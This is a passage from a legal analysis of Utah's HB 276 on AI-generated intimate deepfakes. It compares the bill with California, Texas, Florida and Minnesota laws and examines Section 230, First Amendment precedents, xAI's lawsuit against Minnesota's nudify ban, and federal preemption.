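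AB 621 also would not cover most of the bikini pictures that prompted the letter. Its definition of "nude" requires visible genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple. A picture of someone in a transparent bikini probably meets that definition, because the nipple only has to be visible, whereas Utah's law requires it to be "uncovered". Pictures with white fluid on a clothed body fit AB 621 less well than Utah's law, because AB 621 covers semen only when it passes "from the penis directly onto the depicted individual" during sexual conduct, and many of the Grok pictures apparently showed nobody else.

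A plaintiff who has suffered harm can choose statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000 for each work, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. The plaintiff can also recover the defendant's profits, punitive damages and attorney fees. If a site makes one fake of each of 100 women and they all sue, it faces $150,000 to $5 million in statutory damages without any finding of malice. Utah's January bill had a higher minimum of $1 million for the same 100 fakes.

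AB 621 also lets the attorney general, district attorneys, city attorneys and county counsel sue. They don't have to prove that anyone suffered harm, and they can collect $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if there was malice. They could collect $2.5 million for the same 100 fakes if a court counts each one as a violation.

### Firms that keep nudify sites running

A nudify site may have an anonymous owner abroad, but it probably depends on established companies for hosting or payments. California's AB 621 lets victims and public prosecutors take action against those companies. A victim can send a company, such as the site's payment processor, evidence of what the site does. She must also name the site, describe the company's services to it and give her contact details. If the company hasn't taken all necessary steps within 30 days to stop serving the site, the law presumes that it is facilitating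 the abuse, and the victim can sue it.

The processor can try to rebut the presumption, and a court can extend the 30 days to protect a police investigation. Internet providers are not liable merely for carrying traffic. AB 621 doesn't list the services it covers, but hosting and payment processing seem to qualify easily, since few commercial sites could operate without them. App stores and advertising networks are less certain to qualify.

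Texas also makes payment companies liable, but without the 30-day period. A victim there has to show that the company recklessly processed payment for making or disclosing the fake, and that it knew, or recklessly disregarded, that she had not consented. California's procedure is more practical for victims, because a victim's own email helps establish what the company knew.

San Francisco's city attorney has also acted against app stores, sending Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July 2026 (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). HB 276 has no rule for suppliers. More states may adopt one, since MultiState expected the 2026 bills to target payment processors and hosting services as well as AI platforms.

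### San Francisco's lawsuit

San Francisco's lawsuit against nudify sites, which predates these 2025 laws, shows how much work enforcement can take. In August 2024, City Attorney David Chiu sued the owners of the 16 most-visited sites, according to his office's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*. One site told customers they needn't waste time taking a woman on dates when they could get her nudes.

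The suit relied partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets certain public prosecutors act against unlawful business practices. According to the California Assembly, Chiu later sponsored AB 621. The bill's final text declares that nudify services were already subject to the state's deepfake statute, which should help prosecutors in cases about fakes made before 2026.

By February 2026, Chiu's office had served legal papers on eight defendants and was still trying to serve one more. It had settled with two of the eight, Briver LLC and Richard Tang. Chiu expected default judgments, which courts give when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three others. He told the publication Indicator that eleven sites had shut down, "at least in California" (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*).

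Eleven closures are an achievement, but they took a large public law office 18 months, and a site closed in California may still be available elsewhere. The operators who settled or closed their sites may also have been the easiest to find. Since the early results were settlements and expected defaults, they are little evidence of how a court would treat an operator who appeared with good lawyers.

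### Utah beside the other three

| | Utah, HB 276 | California, AB 621 | Texas, SB 441 | Florida, HB 1161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it regulates | Platforms and AI services | People who make and share fakes, nudify services and their suppliers | People who make or share fakes, websites, nudify apps and payment companies | Platforms |
| What a company must have known | AI service: nothing. Platform: it must have received a valid report | That consent was lacking, or it should have known; the law presumes this for nudify services | Nudify app or payment company: that consent was lacking, or it recklessly ignored this. Takedown: it must have received a request | It must have received a valid report |
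| Proof of consent | AI services must run a system that checks identity and keeps records | Signed written agreement | Signed written agreement, under the criminal part | No separate rule for platforms |
| Takedown deadline | 48 hours | None | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| Safe harbor | For platforms and AI services | None for nudify services | For AI developers, against criminal charges only | For good-faith removals only |
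| Special pleading rule | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can victims sue companies? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly, through consumer protection law |
| Fixed damages | None | $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 with malice | None in the act | None in the act |
| Public enforcement | None | State and local prosecutors | Criminal prosecutors; attorney general for repeated takedown failures | Department of Legal Affairs and state attorneys |

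HB 276 also lets people revoke consent at any time, while California gives them three business days. In California, they can't revoke it at all if they had 72 hours to review the agreement before signing it, or if their lawyer, agent or manager approved it in writing. California's rule is easier for companies to follow, but someone who changes their mind after a week has a better argument in Utah.

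### Is Utah's approach better?

The best argument for HB 276 is that it covers more AI services than the other laws and, in return, protects the careful ones. California and Texas apply their toughest rules to tools made mainly for sexual fakes. Utah's ban also covers mainstream chatbots that make fake nude pictures of people. A company can be liable even if nobody there knew about a particular picture, so it is only fair to give it some way to protect itself.

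Utah's safe harbor offers limited certainty because the law never defines "reasonable safeguards". Texas's SB 441 gives AI developers a more concrete defense. They must make users acknowledge a ban on sexual fakes and take technical steps to prevent them, such as filtering pictures before users see them and removing sexual fakes from training data. That defense applies only to criminal charges, but Utah could have put a similar list in its safe harbor.

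Supporters can also argue that Utah's caution will help the law survive in court. In August 2025, a federal judge held that Section 230 barred California from enforcing AB 2655, a law on election deepfakes, against X and the video site Rumble. According to Ballotpedia, that law would have required platforms to block some deceptive content and label more of it. HB 276 requires much less of platforms, since they can wait for a report and then follow a procedure that Congress already requires.

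This supports the takedown half of the argument more than the rest. AI services do more than host what users post, and *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* (Moon, 2026) reports that xAI has already sued to block that state's ban. The pleading rule and fee awards also add little legal protection, because a constitutional challenge would mostly concern what HB 276 prohibits, not how much detail a victim puts in her complaint. Unlike HB 276, AB 621 exempts material of legitimate public concern, a more cautious approach that could matter.

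The strongest evidence against Utah's approach comes from San Francisco. Chiu said that victims had found almost no legal recourse, partly because it is nearly impossible to tell which site made a picture. He has an interest in public enforcement, but the difficulty is real, and HB 276 leaves the victim to identify the site. A prosecutor can investigate a site without starting from one woman's picture. If the operator never responds, a private plaintiff may spend thousands of dollars on a default judgment that she can't collect.

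Public enforcement can also fail, because officials may not bother to use it. Chiu was surprised that nobody had sued these sites before, even though other California prosecutors could have used the same Unfair Competition Law. A private right to sue is valuable when the state does nothing, so California and Texas were sensible to provide both.

Utah could do the same without weakening its safe harbors. The Legislature would have to authorize the Division of Consumer Protection to enforce the Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act and to seek penalties for violations. It would probably also need to fund investigators, since HB 276 appropriated no money.

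## Whether the law can survive federal law and the Constitution

The forum has a defense under Section 230 that Utah can't remove, even if the nurse reports the fake correctly, waits 48 hours and pleads every fact HB 276 requires. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided, and it overrides conflicting state laws. Its few exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property, but not state laws on fake nudes.

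AI services can't rely on Section 230 as easily, because their own software makes the pictures. They are more likely to argue that Utah's consent rule violates the First Amendment, as xAI is already arguing about a broader ban in Minnesota.

### Suing a platform over another person's post

The leading case on ignored complaints is *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). An anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained, then sued AOL for being slow to remove the ads. A federal appeals court held that deciding whether to remove a post is part of a publisher's job, so Section 230 barred the claim. The judges also feared that if a complaint could make a service liable, services would delete whatever anybody complained about. HB 276 creates the kind of liability that the court rejected.

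*Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) is even closer to the nurse's case. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted nude photographs of her in fake profiles, and Yahoo left them up after she asked the company to remove them. The appeals court barred her negligence claim because removing material is something publishers do.

Neither decision binds the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Utah, but most courts take the same approach. Kristian Stout, writing about a different deepfake law in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Minnesota’s Deepfake Crackdown Foreshadows Legal Clashes*, says that for nearly three decades courts have protected platforms from liability for users' speech.

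The nurse's best reply is that Section 230 lets states enforce laws consistent with it. Congress itself requires platforms to remove these pictures within 48 hours, so Utah only adds damages for breaking a duty the forum already has. She could argue that it would be odd for federal law to require the removal and also protect a company that refused.

The forum would answer, probably successfully, that Congress gave the FTC the job of enforcing that duty and left Section 230's limit on state claims in place. A later act of Congress can make an exception to Section 230, but a Utah statute can't.

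The Utah law itself also helps the forum. Under section 13-72b-306, the part on platforms "may not be construed to impose liability" on a platform for acting as the publisher or speaker of somebody else's information. If leaving up a reported fake counts as publishing, this provision cancels most of the right to sue in section 303. The nurse could argue that lawmakers would not have written a section on lawsuits only to cancel it in section 306, so they must have thought that ignoring a notice was different from publishing. Even if a Utah judge accepted that reading, the forum would still have its federal defense.

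A few claims against platforms should survive:

- A site whose owner supplies the fakes has no user to blame, and HB 276 covers such a site if it deals in nonconsensual images regularly.
- A social network whose own AI account posts the fake, as Grok's did on X, may be the source of the picture as well as its host.
- A site that asks its users for nonconsensual fakes may share responsibility for creating them.
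- A platform that promises to remove a picture and then doesn't may be liable for breaking its word. Barnes could pursue that claim because a Yahoo employee had told her the company would act. It doesn't depend on HB 276.

An ordinary forum that merely ignores a report is in none of these groups. For the nurse, the right to sue may therefore be worth very little. (At least HB 276 wouldn't make her pay the fees of a forum that won on Section 230 alone and not on its safe harbor.)

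### Whose picture is it when AI makes it?

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that someone else provided. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing a piece of information counts as a provider of it. An AI service will therefore argue that its user made the picture by supplying the photograph and the request. In its Minnesota complaint, xAI describes Grok's output as images and videos "that users create".

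But the model created the naked body from the user's photograph of a clothed woman. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court gave a close analogy. If a user writes that someone "did not steal the artwork" and the website deletes the word "not", the website is responsible for the libel because its edit made an innocent message harmful.

The Tenth Circuit's leading case is *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), about a website that sold private phone records gathered by outside researchers. The court held that a service is responsible for offensive content if it specifically encourages the development of what makes the content offensive. A nudify site does that in its advertising. A chatbot's operator that tries to block nudity and fails once can argue that it discouraged the picture. Even then, the victim probably has the better case, because the company's model created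 the offensive part of the picture.

Recent chatbot cases haven't settled whether Section 230 protects what a chatbot generates. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue claims that a chatbot app her son had used before his suicide was a defective product. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false text from ChatGPT. Neither court based its decision on Section 230. xAI doesn't seem to have raised it in the Minnesota case either, since AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories. xAI may have had tactical reasons for holding the defense back, but it would have had an easy way to attack the ban if it thought Section 230 clearly protected Grok.

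Utah's promise not to impose liability on publishers applies only to the part of the law on platforms, so it gives AI services no extra protection.

### How laws on real intimate images survived

Pictures count as speech under the First Amendment. A few kinds of speech, such as obscenity, defamation and child sexual abuse material, get little or no protection. If a law restricts other speech because of its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, using the least restrictive means that would work. Most laws fail this test. Laws that don't target content face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and allows a looser fit between the law and that interest.

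Three state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images, by somewhat different routes.

Rebekah VanBuren, the defendant in *State v. VanBuren* (2019), used a man's Facebook account to post nude photographs that a woman had sent him there. The Vermont Supreme Court refused to declare such images unprotected by the First Amendment, but it upheld the state's law on posting them without consent under strict scrutiny because the state has a compelling interest in protecting people's privacy. The prosecution still failed because the state couldn't show that the woman had a reasonable expectation of privacy in pictures she had sent him.

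Bethany Austin, the defendant in *People v. Austin* (2019), found nude pictures that another woman had sent to Austin's fiancé, and sent copies to his family to explain why the engagement had ended. The Illinois court upheld the state's law under intermediate scrutiny, with two judges dissenting. It saw the law as a privacy rule that depended on consent, much like the rules for medical records.

In *State v. Casillas* (2020), a man took a sex video from a former girlfriend's online account and distributed it. The Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the state's law against sharing such images because of the law's limits, which Masnick (2026) quotes at length in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*. The law defined the images precisely and covered only intentional sharing without consent. The defendant had to know, or have reason to know,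 that the person shown expected privacy. The law also had seven exemptions, including for matters of public interest, science and education.

### Does the same reasoning cover fakes?

Unlike a leaked photograph, a fake doesn't reveal what someone's body looks like, so a company can argue that nobody's privacy is at stake and that *VanBuren* and *Casillas* don't apply. HB 276 addresses this argument by defining a person's "reasonable expectation of privacy" to include not having an intimate image of them generated without their consent. The legislature can set that definition for its own statute, but courts decide for themselves whether the interest it protects is compelling.

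Utah's better answer is that a realistic fake can do much the same harm as a leaked nude. People who see it can't tell that it reveals nothing private. Megan Hurley, one of three women who testified to a Minnesota House committee in February 2026, had never taken or exchanged nudes. After a man she knew made fakes of her, she missed two months of work, spent her savings and went into debt.

The state can also rely on the law of defamation. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat all lies as unprotected speech, but it left in place the traditional rules on lies that injure particular people. An unlabeled fake nude falsely suggests that the person shown posed for it. This argument doesn't work for a fake with a clear "AI-generated" caption, which may deceive nobody. HB 276 probably covers captioned fakes too, and the state would have more trouble defending the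 law in a case about one of those than in a case about an uncaptioned fake.

*United States v. Anderson* (2014) offers Utah some support. The defendant had put a girl's face on the body of an adult woman having sex. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that now has xAI's case, upheld the charge because of the harm to the girl. It applied strict scrutiny rather than treating the image as automatically unprotected, since nobody had abused a child to make it. But protecting children is among the strongest interests a state can have, and a court might give less weight to the same harm to an adult.

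A law against publishing realistic sexual fakes of private people without their consent would probably survive. It is less certain that a state can stop an AI service from giving one user a picture that nobody else will see. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court protected people's right to possess obscene films at home, and someone who orders a fake could claim a similar interest. The state could reply that his freedom to fantasize doesn't require letting a company make him a realistic copy of someone else's body, and that the copy can leak at any time. Courts could reasonably disagree about this.

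### Minnesota's ban and xAI's lawsuit

Minnesota's HF 1606 forbids companies to let users access, download or use their services to "nudify" an image. An image is nudified if it is altered or generated to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original didn't show, and a reasonable person would believe the part is really that person's. The definition of "intimate part" comes from Minnesota's sexual assault laws and includes the buttocks, inner thigh and breast. The ban has no exception for consent, but it exempts tools that require substantial skill and judgment from a human creator, such as ordinary photo editors.

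Minnesota's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company violates the state's AI nudification ban (Kosseff, *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, 2026). Victims can also sue for damages (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026).

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It accepted that the state may act against the spread of fake nudes made without consent. Its complaint was that this ban is overbroad, meaning that it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the harmful kind. According to the company, the ban covers images with no nudity, images that the subject wanted and images with political or artistic value. One of its examples was a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. It also objected that a company could be liable without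 knowing about a picture, and that the state could rely on existing laws against sharing.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state argues mainly that Grok's image generator is a tool and that banning a feature of a tool regulates conduct, not speech. It also argues that xAI can't speak for users who want to nudify people, because xAI's own rules forbid it and the company has sued a user over it. The state compares existing laws that only target sharing to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. It also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court made it hard to strike down a whole law without showing that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones.

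Some of this is persuasive. xAI says it suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and made more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation. It gave no comparable figures for legitimate pictures that the ban would stop.

The state's answer on satire is weaker. It argues that satire is exempt because nobody takes it as fact, but the ban depends on whether the body part looks real, and an obvious joke can include a realistic bare chest. The state also says that a satirist could use Photoshop instead, which would be unnecessary if satire were clearly exempt. On consent, the state suggests that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, but strict scrutiny requires the state to have a good reason for forbidding a deepfake.

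Masnick, the most forceful critic, calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad" because it lacks the consent and state-of-mind limits that saved the state's earlier law on real images. He notes that it also covers images of adults, so the state can't defend all of it as a child abuse law.

| Date in 2026 | Ruling or event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | The governor signs the ban, after a combined legislative vote of 197–1 |
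| 27 July | xAI sues |
| 31 July | Judge Donovan Frank refuses a temporary restraining order |
| 1 August | The ban takes effect |
| By 20 August | The US Justice Department files in support of xAI |
| 4 September | Frank refuses a preliminary injunction, and xAI appeals |
| By 9 September | Frank refuses to block the ban during the appeal |
| 2 October | The Eighth Circuit blocks it during the appeal |

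None of these rulings decides whether the ban is constitutional. Frank's decision rested mainly on timing. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his reasoning that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. AI Challenge Watch notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that he also considered changes xAI had already made to Grok in Minnesota when he assessed harm. He gave similar reasons when he refused to block the ban during the appeal, according to *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (Miller, 2026).

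The Eighth Circuit then put the ban on hold, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Courts consider a challenger's chances of winning when they grant this kind of order, so it is mildly bad news for Minnesota, but the one-sentence order gave no reasons. In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), so its judges aren't hostile to every such law. Kosseff wrote on 4 November that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have had before a state can hold it liable. The court doesn't seem to have decided the appeal by early December.

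### Which objections would reach Utah?

An Eighth Circuit ruling won't bind courts in Utah, but they will consider it. HB 276 avoids some of the problems xAI found in Minnesota's ban.

| xAI's objection | Does it apply to HB 276? |
|---|---|
| The ban covers pictures that the subject agreed to | No, although getting consent is a burden |
| It covers pictures without nudity | Mostly no, because Utah uses the narrower federal definition |
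| It has no exception for political, artistic or journalistic work | Yes |
| A company can be liable without knowing about a picture | Yes, unless a safe harbor applies |
| Laws against sharing would restrict less speech | Yes |

Suppose a cartoonist asks an AI service for a realistic nude of a governor, to run above the caption "The emperor has no clothes". HB 276 requires the governor's consent, which the cartoonist won't get. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a vulgar sexual parody of a public figure because no reasonable reader would take it as fact. Utah could respond that the cartoonist may still draw the governor or ask for an obviously fake picture. The Legislature could have avoided the dispute with an exception for matters of public concern, like the one in California's AB 621.

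*Smith v. California* (1959) is a good precedent for the objection about knowledge. The Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. It reasoned that booksellers would sell only the books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. An AI service facing strict liability might likewise refuse lawful requests, such as nudes for a medical textbook or an adult performer's own pictures.

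Utah's safe harbors do address this, because a service with reasonable safeguards isn't liable for a picture it didn't know about. That makes Utah's rule closer to a negligence standard than Minnesota's. But the service has to prove that it qualifies, and the vagueness that worries small firms is also a constitutional weakness.

Utah also can't easily use Minnesota's argument that its law regulates a tool rather than speech. HB 276 forbids a service to deliver particular pictures, depending on what they show and who consented, rather than banning a feature, so a court will probably treat it as a law on speech. But it is much more like the consent-based laws that courts upheld in Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota. Overall, Utah's consent rule has a better chance of surviving than Minnesota's ban, and a court worried about satire could protect a cartoonist without striking down the whole rule.

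The provenance rules raise a separate issue because they require companies to disclose information. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require businesses to give factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell if the burden is reasonable. A hidden record of when and how a file was made seems to meet that test, though a company could argue that *Zauderer* covers only advertising.

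### Who could challenge the law before a victim uses it?

xAI could sue Minnesota's attorney general because he enforces the ban. No Utah official enforces the Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court mostly refused to let abortion clinics challenge a Texas law in advance, because private plaintiffs enforced it and the clinics had almost no proper official to sue. An AI company would face the same difficulty in Utah.

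Even where officials enforce a law, an early challenge can fail. X sued over Minnesota's election deepfake law, and in December 2025 a judge held that X lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim before enforcement, FindLaw reported. The ruling left X's First Amendment claim undecided, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

The consent rule will therefore probably take effect on 1 January before any court has examined it. The first ruling may come when a victim sues a company and the company argues that the rule is unconstitutional. Utah can ask to defend its statute, but the victim would still have to argue, or pay a lawyer to argue, a question that could go to the Supreme Court. The provenance act is easier to challenge early because the Division of Consumer Protection enforces it, so a company could sue the division's director.

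### The White House and Congress

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatens some federal broadband money, and calls for a national law that would override state ones. A president can't preempt state laws by order; Congress has to pass a law, or an agency has to use power that Congress gave it. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) therefore overstates the order's effect when it describes it as preempting states from governing AI.

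The order says that this proposed national law should leave some state rules alone, including rules on child safety and on a state's own use of AI. Utah's standards for state agency websites fit the second exception. The rules on intimate fakes fit the first only when the person shown is a child. The exceptions limit only what the administration should propose to Congress. They don't stop the Justice Department from opposing a state law in court. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) shows that the department is willing to oppose a state law on sexual deepfakes.

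The White House opposed another Utah AI bill during the 2026 session. HB 286, from Representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophic harm and protecting children, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to an AI-written summary from the Better Utah Institute. A House committee backed it unanimously. The White House then sent a letter calling it "unfixable", and the bill stalled on the House floor. It went back to the Rules Committee on 3 March, two days before HB 276 passed, and died there.

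Cabrera reports that Republican leaders would not support regulating how companies develop AI. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns about a state legislating on national security. Fiefia insisted that his bill didn't regulate development, and a group of bereaved parents complained that the White House had named no specific objection. HB 276 was easier to accept because it regulates what a service gives its users, and its takedown rule repeats a law that Trump signed. A federal challenge to it is therefore less likely, but the Minnesota filing came six months after the letter about HB 286, so Utah can't rule one out.

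Congress could settle whether federal law overrides HB 276. The House voted in May 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on most state AI rules, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Members of Congress have continued to introduce bills to override state AI laws, including the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, which would temporarily suspend many of them. Any bill that hasn't passed will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after HB 276 takes effect. The DEFIANCE Act, still pending in the House, doesn't appear to replace state claims.

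A platform could also argue that the Take It Down Act overrides Utah's law, since Congress chose the FTC as the enforcer. This defense is weaker than Section 230. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a state may provide damages for breaking a duty that matches a federal one, and HB 276 expressly leaves the federal takedown duty unchanged.

### Pictures that cross state lines

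Unlike the provenance act, the chapter on intimate fakes doesn't define users as Utah residents. On a literal reading, a woman in Ohio could sue a California company in a Utah court over a picture it made for a man in Texas. The court would almost certainly dismiss that case because it has no connection to Utah.

The case is harder if the woman lives in Utah. The company would say that it delivered the picture in Texas and that, under *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), an injury to a Utah resident isn't enough to give a Utah court jurisdiction over it. She would cite *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), in which the Supreme Court let injured people sue Ford in their own states over cars it had first sold elsewhere, because Ford served the markets in those states. Her argument is reasonable if the company also offers its image generator to people in Utah.

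She must then show that HB 276 applies to a delivery in Texas. Courts generally presume that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders unless the legislature clearly says otherwise. The missing definition helps her a little, since lawmakers evidently knew how to limit a rule to Utah residents. But leaving out that limit doesn't clearly extend the law to Texas. Her claim would be much safer if the user had been in Utah.

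The Constitution also limits how far a state can burden commerce elsewhere. In *ACLU v. Johnson* (1999), the Tenth Circuit blocked a New Mexico law on sexual material online, partly because it regulated conduct outside the state. That precedent has looked weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Because HB 276 treats Utah companies no better than outside ones, a challenge on this ground would probably fail unless a plaintiff tried to apply the law to a picture with hardly any link to Utah.

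xAI told the Minnesota court that it would suspend features for users there, MPR News (2026) reported. A company could do the same in Utah, and that should remove most of the risk. It wouldn't entirely rule out a claim from a Utah woman over a picture that someone ordered in another state.

### What the severability clause would save

Under section 13-72b-401, if a final court decision invalidates one provision of the chapter, or one application of a provision, the rest stays in force. If a court decided that Utah can't require consent for the governor's picture, the rule would still protect a private person, such as a nurse. If Section 230 bars suits against ordinary forums, victims could still sue AI services, and also sites that supply fakes themselves.

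Courts usually respect severability clauses. In *Leavitt v. Jane L.* (1996), the Supreme Court reversed a Tenth Circuit decision that had discarded valid provisions of Utah's abortion law along with invalid ones, even though the Legislature had clearly asked courts to separate them.

The severability clause could also work against companies. If a court struck down the pleading rule for suits against AI services but left the right to sue, the companies would argue that lawmakers offered the protections and the liability as a package and would never have passed one without the other. The bill's history supports that argument, since the February rewrite added nearly all the protections. But the clause directs courts to keep what remains, with no exception for the parts that companies bargained for.

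The severability clause applies only after a "final decision", so it doesn't directly cover a temporary order like the one in Minnesota, but a judge issuing such an order would normally block only the disputed provisions. The clause is also limited to the chapter on intimate fakes. The provenance act has none, though the Utah Legislature's summary of the bill mentions "a severability clause" without saying which half it covers. If part of the provenance act were struck down, a court would ask whether lawmakers would have passed the remaining rules alone. They probably would have, since the duties of platforms, camera makers and AI developers don't depend on one another.
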